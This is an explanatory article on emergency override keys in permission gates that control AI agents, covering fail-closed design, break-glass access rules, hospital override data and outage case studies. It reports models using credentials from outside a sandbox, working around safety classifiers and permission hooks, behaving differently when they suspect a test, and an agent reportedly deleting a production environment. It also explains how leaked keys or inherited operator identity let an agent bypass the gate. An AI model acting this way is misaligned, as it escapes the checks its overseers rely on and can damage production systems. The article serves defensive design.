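# Emergency override keys in permission-gated AI systems: how they bypass the gate under time pressure, and safer designs

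## Permission gates in AI systems and why they need an emergency way through

An emergency override key is a credential that lets a person change a computer system without the approval the system normally requires. Hospitals and cloud companies keep such keys for when ordinary access fails or takes too long. Companies that hand operational work to AI agents need them too, because an agent's changes usually have to pass a check, and the check can break.

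An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a command that changes a database or deploys new software. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, acts through a tool, looks at the result and plans again, with little supervision. Its scale of autonomy runs from level 0, where a model answers one request and stops, to level 4, where it plans, acts and learns continuously. The survey rates security risk as higher at higher levels because the agent's behavior gets harder to predict and audit. A permission gate requires software or a person to approve an agent's action before it takes effect. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, most production systems include points where a person can inspect a proposed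 action and approve or reject it.

### From request to log

Suppose a company's operations agent looks after its live systems, which engineers call production. The agent may read logs freely but needs approval to change anything. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) covers almost exactly this case in a design for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across a cluster of machines.

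An alert reports errors at the payments checkout. The agent reads the logs, which the gate allows without approval, and concludes that restarting the checkout service should help. It sends a request that names a tool (restart) and the arguments (which service, in which part of production). The gate's rules require a human's approval for a restart in production, so it suspends the call. The engineer on call sees where the task came from, the agent's reasons, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. If the engineer approves, the gate passes the call to a tool server, a program that holds the credential for changing the cluster, and the tool server carries out the restart. The cluster also checks the request before accepting it. Every step from the alert onward goes into a single log.

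The approval covers only that one call. The gate ties it to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's name and arguments, and the approval expires, so nobody can reuse it for something else. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar design in which the system saves the complete request before it asks the approver, so that what runs is what the approver saw. Meanwhile, the agent can work on other tasks.

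A credential is anything a system accepts as proof that the holder may act, such as a password, a token, or a cryptographic key. A standing credential works at all times, even when no one needs it. A short-lived credential serves one task and expires within minutes or hours. A credential's scope is the set of systems and actions it reaches. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent never sees the credentials needed to change production, and *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) likewise leaves the secrets with a separate custodian. Both keep credentials from the agent because a gate works only if the agent has no other route to the system.

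Many requests never reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first applies rules forbidding certain actions, then rules allowing low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a human. The allow rules exist because people who face too many prompts start to approve by reflex. Wei and Xiong divide actions by whether anyone can undo them. Standing authority may cover reads and reversible writes, while payments, disclosures and physical movements need fresh human approval. Podala Narasimha is stricter about production, where reads go through automatically, direct changes need approval, and deletions are refused even if an approver at the gate would allow them. An emergency key might therefore skip a required approval or permit an action the gate always refuses, and a company that issues one ought to know which it does.

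*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a live test of such a check, with a $5,000 bounty, in which attackers tried to talk an agent into unauthorized actions. Under a permissive policy, social engineering succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, which software enforced before each tool call, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds. The software part of a gate therefore adds almost no delay. The delay comes from waiting for a person to wake up and read the request, and from breakdowns.

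### When the gate itself fails

Suppose the same incident happens at 2 a.m., and the approval service, the part of the gate that shows requests to the engineer and records the answers, fails while customer payments are down. The agent can still read logs and may well have the right diagnosis. The engineer is awake and agrees with it but has no way to approve the restart, so the restart waits even though nobody has judged it unsafe.

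A gate fails closed if it refuses all actions when it is not working, and fails open if it allows them. Designers of gates for agents mostly choose to fail closed, and they also don't count an approver's failure to answer as approval. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the system terminates or holds a request that times out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests notifying the person again, falling back on a safe default or giving up gracefully.

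Failing closed is meant to guard against attackers as much as accidents. Kubernetes' *secure your admission controllers and webhooks* (2022) points out that an attacker can get past a fail-open gate by disabling it. Such a gate protects nothing during a failure, which gives people a reason to cause one. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, likewise requires that the controller never execute the model's raw output merely because the authorization component has crashed.

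A permission gate can lock out the people who have to repair it, or even block its own repair. *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, the Kubernetes project's official guidance, gives an example. An admission webhook is a gate program that the cluster calls before it creates or changes things. If the webhook doesn't respond, the cluster rejects the request by default. A webhook might admit new programs only if they carry a certain label, while its own program lacks that label. If the machine it runs on becomes unhealthy, the cluster tries to start a new copy elsewhere, and the webhook rejects the copy. The guidance suggests exempting the area of the cluster where the webhook runs. This works, but it lets anyone who can start programs in that area bypass the check, so the guidance also advises restricting access to it.

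Podala Narasimha's rules for agents apply at the same stage of the cluster's request handling and also reject requests on failure. They run inside the cluster's central server, so they don't depend on a separate program, but the approval gateway in front of them is a separate program that can go down.

Lockouts of this kind happen to well-run companies. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of its customers' websites, had two outages in late 2025. On November 18 the network failed for about two hours and ten minutes, and on December 5 it stopped serving 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that in both cases the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair. Turnstile, the Cloudflare product that tells humans from bots on the customer dashboard's login page, was also down in November,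 so customers without an open session or an access token could not get in to change their settings.

A failure at Google in June 2025 comes closer to the 2 a.m. case. Google Cloud uses a service to check incoming requests for authorization, policy and quotas. On June 12, a policy change with blank fields reached that service's databases and crashed the service in every region, and customers' requests began to return errors. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), which reproduces Google's incident report, also records that Ventrata's own web checkout and payment processing stopped working properly. Google had shipped the faulty feature with a "red-button", which is a good example of a narrow emergency way through because it switched off only that policy path and gave no one general access. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready to roll out after about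 25 and finished the rollout within 40, though one of the largest regions needed up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

A similar failure affected AI services on February 27, 2026, when a configuration change disrupted the safety-filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reported that customers using the models through its cloud had raised error rates for one hour and 58 minutes. It does not say whether the filter fails closed by design, but customers whose queries returned errors were blocked either way. None of these incidents involved the approval service of an AI agent, but an agent that depends on such a service has the same weakness, because a broken check can block work that could otherwise go ahead.

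Companies can soften the choice between failing open and failing closed. Kubernetes suggests that critical checks fail closed and less critical ones fail open. According to Cloudflare's *code orange fail small complete*, its systems now fall back on the last working configuration where they can, and otherwise fail open or closed depending on the product. Its bot detector fails open, because letting some bots through for a while is better than downtime. Google promised after the June outage to make its policy checks fail open too. Failing open is sensible where an hour without the check does little harm, which is hardly true of an agent's permission to change production. An old copy of the rules wouldn't help the engineer at 2 a.m. either, because those rules also require a human's approval, and the service that records it is still down.

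The usual compromise is therefore to keep the gate closed and give a few people a way past it. An emergency key is a credential kept for urgent maintenance that lets its user act without the gate's normal approval. A key-holder is a person entitled to use the key or to approve its use. An override is a single use of the key to do something the gate would have refused or delayed. The established security term for the wider arrangement is break-glass access, which is normally forbidden, becomes available when someone declares an emergency, and leaves a record for review.

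There is also a practical argument for an official key. Wei and Xiong remark that a check too slow for its users "gets bypassed", and the same is likely when a check stops working altogether. Staff with no approved way through are likely to improvise one, and nobody will have limited its scope. But official keys also add risk, as Cloudflare's response to its outages shows. Before the outages, only a handful of people could use its break-glass routes, and those routes reached few tools. The company has since built backup authorization for 18 key services and rehearsed it on April 7, 2026 with more than 200 staff. This should speed up repairs, but it also gives more people more ways past the gate, which somebody could steal or misuse.

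### Stopping, getting back in, and overriding

People use "emergency access" for powers that have little in common. The power to stop an agent raises the fewest problems because it doesn't let anyone do anything new, so designers can make it easy to use. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, recommends a switch that cuts off all traffic from an agent application during an incident. Podala Narasimha's kill switch revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its running copies and isolates it on the network. *AuthGuard-R* goes a little further and authorizes a few robot actions in advance for times when the gate, clock or network is down: stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position, or ask a human for help. This approach suits robots because halting usually leaves them in a safer state, but it only partly applies to the payments case,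 where the halted checkout is the emergency.

Regaining access means letting people back into a system that has locked them out, for instance because the login service is down. In principle, it restores powers they already had. At 2 a.m., it would let an administrator into the broken approval service to repair it. The engineer would then approve the restart in the usual way, and every change to production would still pass through the gate.

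An override permits an action that the gate would refuse or cannot currently approve. The engineer uses the emergency key to restart the checkout directly, which is probably the fastest fix for customers. An override is also the only one of these powers that expands what can be done. The gate would have approved one restart of one service, but the key permits any action within its scope, which may include deletions that the gate never allows any agent to make.

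In practice, one credential often lets an administrator both regain access to a system and override its permission gate. NHIMG's *break glass accounts expose the real problem in emergency access* describes accounts that let administrators recover systems when the login system fails, and that skip approval gates to do so. An administrator who opens such an account to repair the approval service could also use it to rewrite the approval rules. The account's name doesn't show whether it allows both, so one has to check its scope.

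### Whether an override is a backdoor

A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal checks, and the word usually implies that the system's owner or users do not know about it. An emergency key also bypasses the checks by design, so whether it counts as a backdoor depends on how important secrecy is to the definition.

Some sources don't consider an emergency override a bypass, because it can be an explicit rule of the system that applies when an emergency is declared. KBI.Media's *Break Glass Accounts* compares such accounts to a fire alarm behind a pane of glass, which has to be broken deliberately and visibly, though it grants that the accounts are far more controversial. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives the most careful version of this view. In its design, only a service called a broker can change the system, and it normally acts for agents only on a valid certificate.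 In an emergency, a human operator can sign an override request, which the broker checks against a separate policy. Each override raises an alert and is permanently recorded in the ledger. The paper argues that this path preserves its formal guarantee about agents' own actions, because agents have no access to the break-glass credentials.

The argument holds only if the credential is kept where an agent can't get it. Podala Narasimha's rules for the cluster distinguish agents by the identity attached to each request, and they block deletion and shutdown only for agent identities. An agent that obtained an engineer's emergency key would make requests under the engineer's identity, so the rules would not apply to it.

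Other writers worry more about misuse of the key. Haber's *Break Glass Accounts* compares unmanaged emergency accounts to the back door of an office building propped open for an intruder, but insists that organizations need them. Hoop.dev's *Least Privilege Break-Glass Access* warns that break-glass access without tight policies, temporary elevation and monitoring "becomes a hidden backdoor". Haber works for a company that sells access-management products and Hoop.dev sells one too, so both have a commercial interest in the warning. But the risk is clear without relying on vendors, because a thief who steals the key gains the same power whether or not a policy documents it.

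Declaring and logging an override means it is no longer secret, and people behave differently when they know a colleague will read the record. This does much less to reduce the danger, since reviewers can use a log to identify who deleted the payments database but not to restore it. As NHIMG notes, an emergency account that staff begin to use for ordinary work becomes a standing administrative credential. Reviewers can then no longer tell from its appearance in the log that anything unusual has happened.

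## How an override is written into access rules

A program checks whether a certain person may do a certain thing to a certain object, and an ordinary access rule returns permit or deny. Wei and Xiong trace this three-part check to work on operating systems between 1966 and 1976, and later systems have kept it. If permit and deny are the only results, an override has to happen outside the rules. Someone logs in to a more powerful account, and the system treats whatever they do there as routine.

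Break-glass access control adds a third answer: denied, but available to a named person who declares an emergency and accepts certain duties. The usual duties are to give a reason, to let an alert go out to colleagues and to answer for the decision in a review. For a request by some person to take some action, the rule might read:

1. If the ordinary rules allow the action, permit it.
2. If they don't, check the emergency policy. If that policy leaves out the action, or the person is not a key-holder for it, deny the request.
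3. Otherwise answer "denied, override available" and list the duties.
4. If the person declares an emergency and gives a reason, and the alert goes out, permit this one action, log it and open a review. If anything is missing, the denial stands.

When the engineer asks to restart the checkout at 2 a.m., nobody can record the approval that the ordinary rules require, so the request fails at step 1. The emergency policy covers restarts in production and names the on-call engineer as a key-holder, so the system offers the override. The engineer types "checkout down, approval service not responding", an alert reaches the security lead, and the restart runs. A request to delete the payments database would fail at step 2, provided that the emergency policy excludes deletions. A restart request from the AI agent would also fail at step 2, because the agent is not a key-holder.

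The rule works at 2 a.m. only if steps 3 and 4 don't depend on the approval service that has just failed. Someone also has to decide in advance whether an alert that can't be sent should block the override. The system can check that the engineer gave a reason before it runs the restart. It can also open a review, but nothing in the rule makes anyone finish it.

### From optimistic security to Rumpole

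The idea goes back at least to Dean Povey's work on "optimistic" access control. In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey (1999) complained that security systems weigh the risk of granting access but rarely the risk of refusing it. In Povey's example, an employee with a deadline arrives early, finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration, and can't find the administrator. Povey divides actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which the rules explicitly forbid; and questionable ones, which may be proper but need privileges the user doesn't normally have. Most systems refuse questionable actions, but Povey's grants them, logs them and lets an administrator reverse them later.

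This approach depends on the administrator being able to reverse questionable actions. Povey allows such an action only if a second action could return the data to a valid state, and the log must hold enough information to carry out that second action. The prototype, a Unix program named tudo, saved a copy of each file before a user changed it, so that an administrator could roll back the whole session. Saving every deleted file took too much disk space, so Povey recommends relying on ordinary backups for those. Povey also acknowledged that other programs could read or alter the changed files before anyone rolled them back, so restoring the files might not undo all the damage.

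Whether an action can be undone is a useful test for an AI agent's emergency key. Restarting the checkout passes fairly well, since the engineer can usually start the service again. Deleting a database passes only if there is a recent backup, and a payment to the wrong account may not pass at all. Povey thought that accounting systems should keep strict rules because of fraud, while health care, which is collaborative and short of time, might do better to allow the access and fix any problems later. The payments outage combines the risk of fraud with a shortage of time, which is a reason to let an override restart the payment service but not move money.

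*How to Securely Break into RBAC* (Ferreira et al., 2009) adds a third answer to role-based access control, the common model in which people receive permissions through their job roles. The decision engine can return "break the glass" as well as grant or deny. Unlike Povey's system, which assumes that a questionable request is legitimate, this one refuses by default and makes the user take a deliberate step. In a later thesis, *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems* (2010), Ferreira gives two aims for the approach, which are to handle emergencies in a controlled way and to reduce access that nobody can justify.

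*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes a break-the-glass feature that São João Hospital in Porto began using in May 2009. Portuguese law restricts genetic information to a defined group of specialists. When anyone else tries to open a genetic report, a window cites the law, warns of possible consequences and asks for a reason. The user can claim to belong to the authorized group, claim urgency or write another reason.

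In *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, Brucker and Petritsch (2009) objected that developers usually added such features only after a system was finished. Their model builds these features into the policy as a series of emergency levels, each allowing more than the ordinary rules do. In the payments case, one level might allow restarts, and a higher one might allow changes to the approval rules. The engineer could then use the lower level to fix the checkout without gaining the power to change those rules.

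All of this assumes that somebody knows whether there is an emergency. Rumpole, a policy language by Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman (2014), covers cases where nobody does. Earlier languages treated missing evidence of an emergency as proof that there wasn't one. A Rumpole policy can respond differently depending on whether something is known to be true, known to be false, unknown, or subject to conflicting reports. This matters at 2 a.m., because the fault that broke the approval service may also have broken the monitoring. A company could allow the restart on the engineer's word when the monitors send no data, but require a second person when they show payments working normally.

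*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes an override for health records that applies when a patient's explicit consent is unavailable. The system assesses the request against verified evidence of an emergency and releases only the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency it infers. Under the same approach, a payments alert would unlock only the checkout service. This would be harder to abuse than an override that accepts a typed reason, but it could also shut out an engineer who has correctly identified a fault that the monitors missed.

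Some emergencies are predictable enough to need no override. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) describes a design that restricts access as risk rises but keeps the permissions that designated emergency operations need. Break-glass is left for needs that the design's classification didn't capture. The paper also cites a description of risk-adaptive access control by NIST, the US standards institute, in which the access decision considers the need for an action alongside factors such as the user's location and the strength of the login. A company that has restarted its checkout at night six times could write a narrow ordinary rule allowing the restart. As ordinary rules cover more of these needs, the emergency key's scope can shrink.

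Wei and Xiong point out that access control has always assumed that trusted code fixes the set of possible requests, whereas an AI agent composes its requests as it goes. In their example, permission to use a mail tool doesn't determine which mail the agent sends. An engineer who declares an emergency may therefore be overriding the access rules for a command that a language model wrote. An override for an agent's request should cover only the exact call the engineer read, as an ordinary approval does. Limits on use also need care when several agents work on one incident. Wei and Xiong note that two agents with permission for one purchase each will make two purchases. Similarly, two agents with permission for one emergency restart each could restart the service twice.

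### What laws and standards require

Few legal texts go into this much detail. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to have procedures for obtaining the electronic health information they need during an emergency. Ferreira and colleagues read HIPAA documentation as calling for break-glass access, but the rule does not specify a method. A hospital might partly comply by providing a way to reach records during a power cut, which restores access staff already had without overriding any restrictions.

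NIST's catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, is more specific, and its controls apply to any kind of information system. One control is an audited override of automated access control. The organization defines when and by which roles the override may be used, which amounts to writing steps 2 and 3 of the decision rule. Another control automatically removes or disables temporary and emergency accounts after a set period. The catalog separately lists dual authorization, which requires two people to approve an action.

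These controls are weaker in practice than they look. NIST recommends baseline sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-risk systems. The moderate and high baselines include automatic removal of emergency accounts, but none of the baselines includes the audited override. NIST also treats "accounts of last resort", which organizations keep for events such as a network failure, as separate from emergency accounts and exempts them from automatic removal. Many break-glass accounts are accounts of last resort, so a company could follow the guidance and still have a powerful credential that never expires.

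Norway's health sector has stricter rules, at least on paper. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to electronic patient records, reports that under the national record standard, emergency access is reserved for real emergencies and should very rarely be needed. The sector's security code requires hospitals to follow up every use as an incident. The standard also calls for reports that can reveal whether someone invented an emergency to open a record. Common safeguards include making the user re-enter a password, opening only part of the record at a time and closing access after a set period.

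Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output, and can stop the system. An emergency key is a different kind of override, because it gives its user power over the check on the AI rather than over the AI itself. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to issue one. A company could comply by letting a supervisor reject an agent's proposed restart, even if nobody could force the restart through. The duty is also not yet in force. An amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

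### How often people use overrides

Hospitals have the longest records of override use. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system. Staff used exceptions to the access rules so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that Røstad and Edsberg didn't think "exception" was the right word. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons in it were either picked from a list or uninformative. The informative reasons were still useful because they pointed to needs that the ordinary rules should have met.

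Hystad cites figures from Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009). During one month at eight hospitals in central Norway, staff used the general exception 54,096 times, or in 17% of all record views. They used the same system's separate emergency function 67 times. (Hystad gives this as 0.07% of views, but the first figures imply about 0.02%.) The general exception was an override, but it was meant for lawful, everyday access that the rules did not cover, rather than for emergencies. A company with one key for both purposes would see only the combined total, not how many uses were emergencies.

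Override rates also depend on whether they count patients, staff or record views. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and about 45% of users did so. The share of patients or staff can be much higher than the share of views, because a patient or employee is counted after a single override.

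A rate of 17% suggests that the ordinary rules didn't fit the work, and other Norwegian evidence supports this. In a 2008 survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, which Hystad cites, 26.5% said that missing access had kept them from doing tasks. But 17.6% admitted reading a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. Habit also plays a part. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general exception accounted for about 15% of opened documents, and a third of the people who used it most didn't consciously choose among the listed reasons. Bad rules, snooping and habit can all produce the same log entry, so we can't tell them apart from the overall rate.

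These numbers don't transfer directly to AI agents. As Hystad notes, following Røstad, most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, while health care allows it, because a doctor without the record may harm the patient. An override in a record system also mostly lets someone read, whereas an override in production changes something, and a wrong change can do damage before anyone looks at the log. A 17% override rate would therefore be a more serious problem for an agent's gate than it was for the Norwegian hospitals.

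The Porto hospital added a warning and required a reason before staff outside the authorized group could open a genetic report. From then until the end of 2012, these staff tried to open reports 5,608 times, gave up at the warning 2,537 times (45%) and went ahead 3,071 times. Authorized staff opened reports only 567 times in the same period, so outsiders made 84% of the openings, the same share as before the change. The warning stopped many attempts but did not change who mostly read the reports, so the authorized group was probably too small.

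The 45% figure also doesn't measure how much misuse the warning prevented. Nearly all of those who gave up closed the browser, and Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some of them restarted it and tried again. Others may have needed the report. In the Norwegian survey, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading something they ought to have read because the system would log it. Duties that deter snooping can also deter legitimate use, including an engineer's use of an override during an outage.

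The reasons people gave are no better as evidence of emergencies. Urgency was the most common reason in Porto, given for 40% of overrides. One of the three heaviest users chose it for 134 of 137 overrides, while another claimed membership of the authorized group all 131 times. Their choices look more like personal habits than descriptions of each case. More than half of those who wrote their own reason said that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. The hospital could have written an ordinary rule to give such doctors access.

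Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports a much lower figure for a group of AI agents that review engineers' proposed code changes and can block them. If a human reviewer comments "break glass", the system approves the change whatever the agents found. Cloudflare added this override to ship urgent fixes and to keep working when an AI provider was down. Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, roughly the system's first month, engineers used the phrase 288 times across 48,095 proposed changes, or 0.6%, the figure in the report that the company is proudest of.

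The figure is encouraging, since engineers under pressure to ship could have typed two words at any time and mostly didn't. But Cloudflare's gate leans toward approval, which leaves people less to override. It blocks a change for a critical finding but not for a single warning. The agents produced about 7,400 critical findings that month, or roughly 26 for every override. The override rate per blocked change is probably higher, because one change can contain several critical findings and the agents repeat each finding until someone deals with it. The number of blocked changes would be a better denominator than all proposed changes, but Cloudflare doesn't give it.

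Developers can also get past an objection without breaking the glass. If a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged" to a finding, the AI treats it as resolved. If the developer disagrees with the finding, the coordinating agent reads the argument and may accept it. The 0.6% may therefore leave out some cases that another company would record as overrides.

Even a complete count wouldn't show whether the 288 overrides were justified. Some may have protected customers from an outage, and others may have released a bug that an agent had found. To find out, Cloudflare would have to track those changes in production and compare the faults they caused with the harm that waiting would have done.

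## How an emergency key becomes a standing way around the gate

Using a well-designed override requires passing several checks, from the emergency policy to the alert. Any of these checks can be lost through a decision that seemed sensible at the time, such as saving a password where the next engineer will find it quickly. Once enough of them are gone, anyone who holds the key, which may include the AI agent, can bypass the gate even when there is no emergency.

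### The key works at all times

An emergency key has to work when other systems don't. If staff must first activate it through another service, that service can fail in the same outage as the gate. Companies therefore often keep a standing credential, such as the password to a powerful account, and trust staff not to use it until they need it.

The login system checks only that the password is correct, not whether there is an emergency. The designer assumed that only a key-holder in an emergency would type it. That assumption fails once an engineer copies the password into a repair script, or into the notes that the operations agent reads at the start of every incident. The password then works for anyone who can read the script or the notes. If it gives direct access to the cluster, the gate never receives the request and so cannot refuse it, and the cluster logs a successful login to a genuine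 account.

The agent's share of this risk depends on whether it would use a credential that nobody gave it. Anthropic runs a similar test in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

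Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, so the rates measure how often a model used an existing opening, not how often it could break out of a sound sandbox. The first measure is more useful for emergency keys, because a password left in the notes is also an existing opening. The rates count files as well as credentials, so the rate for credentials alone may be lower.

Even a 3.1% chance of misuse accumulates over many tasks if the key stays within reach. If each task carried the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one misuse in n tasks would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 3.1%, that is about 50% after 22 tasks and 96% after 100. At Mythos 5's rate, it would reach 63% after two tasks. These figures aren't forecasts, because most real tasks probably offer less temptation than a test designed to tempt the agent. But a standing key gives the agent a chance to misuse it on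 every task instead of just one.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the version between those two, found such behavior far less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks. A permission hook is a small program that checks an agent's tool call before it runs, so a broken one is a minor version of the 2 a.m. failure. Very rarely, the model also launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. These behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response from the model, and a single task can take hundreds, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 3.1%. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that is trying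 hard to finish a blocked repair has a reason to use the override key.

The test rate may also be low partly because the model suspected it was being tested. In a different set of Anthropic's tests, its automated behavioral audits, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped one of its choices in 43% of transcripts, and Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior. Without that estimate, it's hard to say how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% would carry over to a production system.

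### The scope exceeds the emergency

Designers tend to give emergency keys a wide scope because nobody can predict which part of a system will break. They expect an engineer who needs to restart the checkout service to use the key only for that. But a tired engineer may name the wrong service, an agent may choose a more drastic repair than a person would, and someone who steals the key would use it for something else entirely. The access check has no record of what the emergency was, so it permits deletions as well as restarts.

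Ordinary credentials have the same problem. In 2025, someone planted a malicious prompt, text that an AI tool may mistake for its user's instructions, in a code editor extension for Amazon's Q assistant. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, blamed an "inappropriately scoped" access token in the configuration of the project's automated build. The build presumably needed a token, but not one that would let an outsider change what users received.

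In March 2026, Amazon gave a similar explanation for an incident on its shopping site. It said that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that its systems let the mistake have "broader impact than it should have". AI's role in that period's outages is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. Either way, the damage from the wiki mistake depended on how far one engineer's change could spread.

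An emergency key is most dangerous when it gives control over access, such as the power to create accounts or edit the gate's rules. An engineer might use the key for ten minutes and leave behind a new account or a looser rule. Changing the emergency password afterward removes neither. The gate enforces the looser rule like any other, so the override continues after the key has stopped working.

A key can also be too narrow to fix the outage. One that only restarts services is useless when the fault is in the database, and Cloudflare found in 2025 that its break-glass routes reached too few tools. A company will discover this problem in the next outage, while a key that is too wide may do no visible harm for years. Companies that learn mainly from their own outages will therefore tend to make the scope too wide.

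### The agent inherits its operator's powers

The simplest way to give an agent access is to run it under the account of the engineer who starts it. The agent chooses its own steps, but this arrangement treats it as a tool and assumes that the engineer still decides what happens. The agent can use any emergency powers in the engineer's account, and its requests reach other systems under the engineer's name alone.

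An AWS outage in December 2025 fits this pattern, though Amazon disputes parts of the story. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported it in the *Financial Times* article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, citing Amazon employees and other people familiar with it. Four people said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

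Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, which Amazon would normally require. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The employee counted at least two such outages in a few months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Three employees said the earlier one involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer.

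Amazon replied publicly the next day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It called the event extremely limited, saying that only one service, Cost Explorer, had failed in one of AWS's 39 regions, that computing, storage and databases had kept working, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reproduces a statement to the news site in which AWS placed the region in mainland China. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

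Amazon's answers about the second incident are harder to reconcile. It told the *Financial Times* that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error", and that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both answers could be true if something went wrong internally without harming any AWS service. As TechTarget points out, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon also called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted.

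Each side has reasons to favor its own account. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and some employees doubted the value of the AI tools that Amazon was pressing them to use, with a target of 80% of developers using AI for coding every week. Amazon sells Kiro and would rather blame a faulty role than the agent. But the two accounts hardly conflict about access. The employees said that the agent had its operator's permissions, and Amazon said that those permissions were too broad. If both are right, the agent's permissions were also too broad.

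Amazon is also right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the health technology company Veradigm, took a similar view in TechTarget's article and questioned why anyone, with or without AI, had that much access to production without peer review. But Amazon's description of the event as "not an AI autonomy issue" leaves out who chose the deletion, which was the agent if the employees' account is correct.

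The credential here was an over-broad role, not a declared emergency key, and neither account mentions a declared emergency. But as with an emergency key, the credential gave more access than the task required, an agent acted with it, and the usual second approval did not apply. An engineer who starts an agent from a break-glass account would create the same situation with a more powerful credential, and the system would record the agent's actions as permitted actions by an authorized engineer.

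Kiro's default authorization request doesn't replace the missing second approval, because the person who answers it is the one running the agent. It checks the agent but not the operator. Amazon did not explain whether the engineer had switched the request off or approved the deletion. Operators may not look closely at what they approve, either. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code-checking tool, and the question was about code rather than production commands. Still, the survey suggests that an operator's approval is a weak check on the operator's own agent. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, though The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers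 access by an agent.

### The requester alone declares the emergency

The engineer closest to a fault usually learns of it first, and waiting for someone else to confirm it uses up the time the override was meant to save. Many designs therefore let the requester declare the emergency, assuming that the requester is honest and has understood the problem. The system can check that the reason field isn't empty, but not that the reason is true. At the hospital in Porto, the people who used the override most gave nearly the same reason every time.

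The declaration is even weaker when an agent is involved, because at 2 a.m. the engineer may know nothing about the outage beyond what the agent has reported. If the engineer pastes the agent's diagnosis into the reason field, the agent has in effect declared the emergency, but the log names the engineer. A reviewer the next morning will find a detailed, plausible and possibly correct reason, but the entry won't show whether anyone checked it against the monitoring data.

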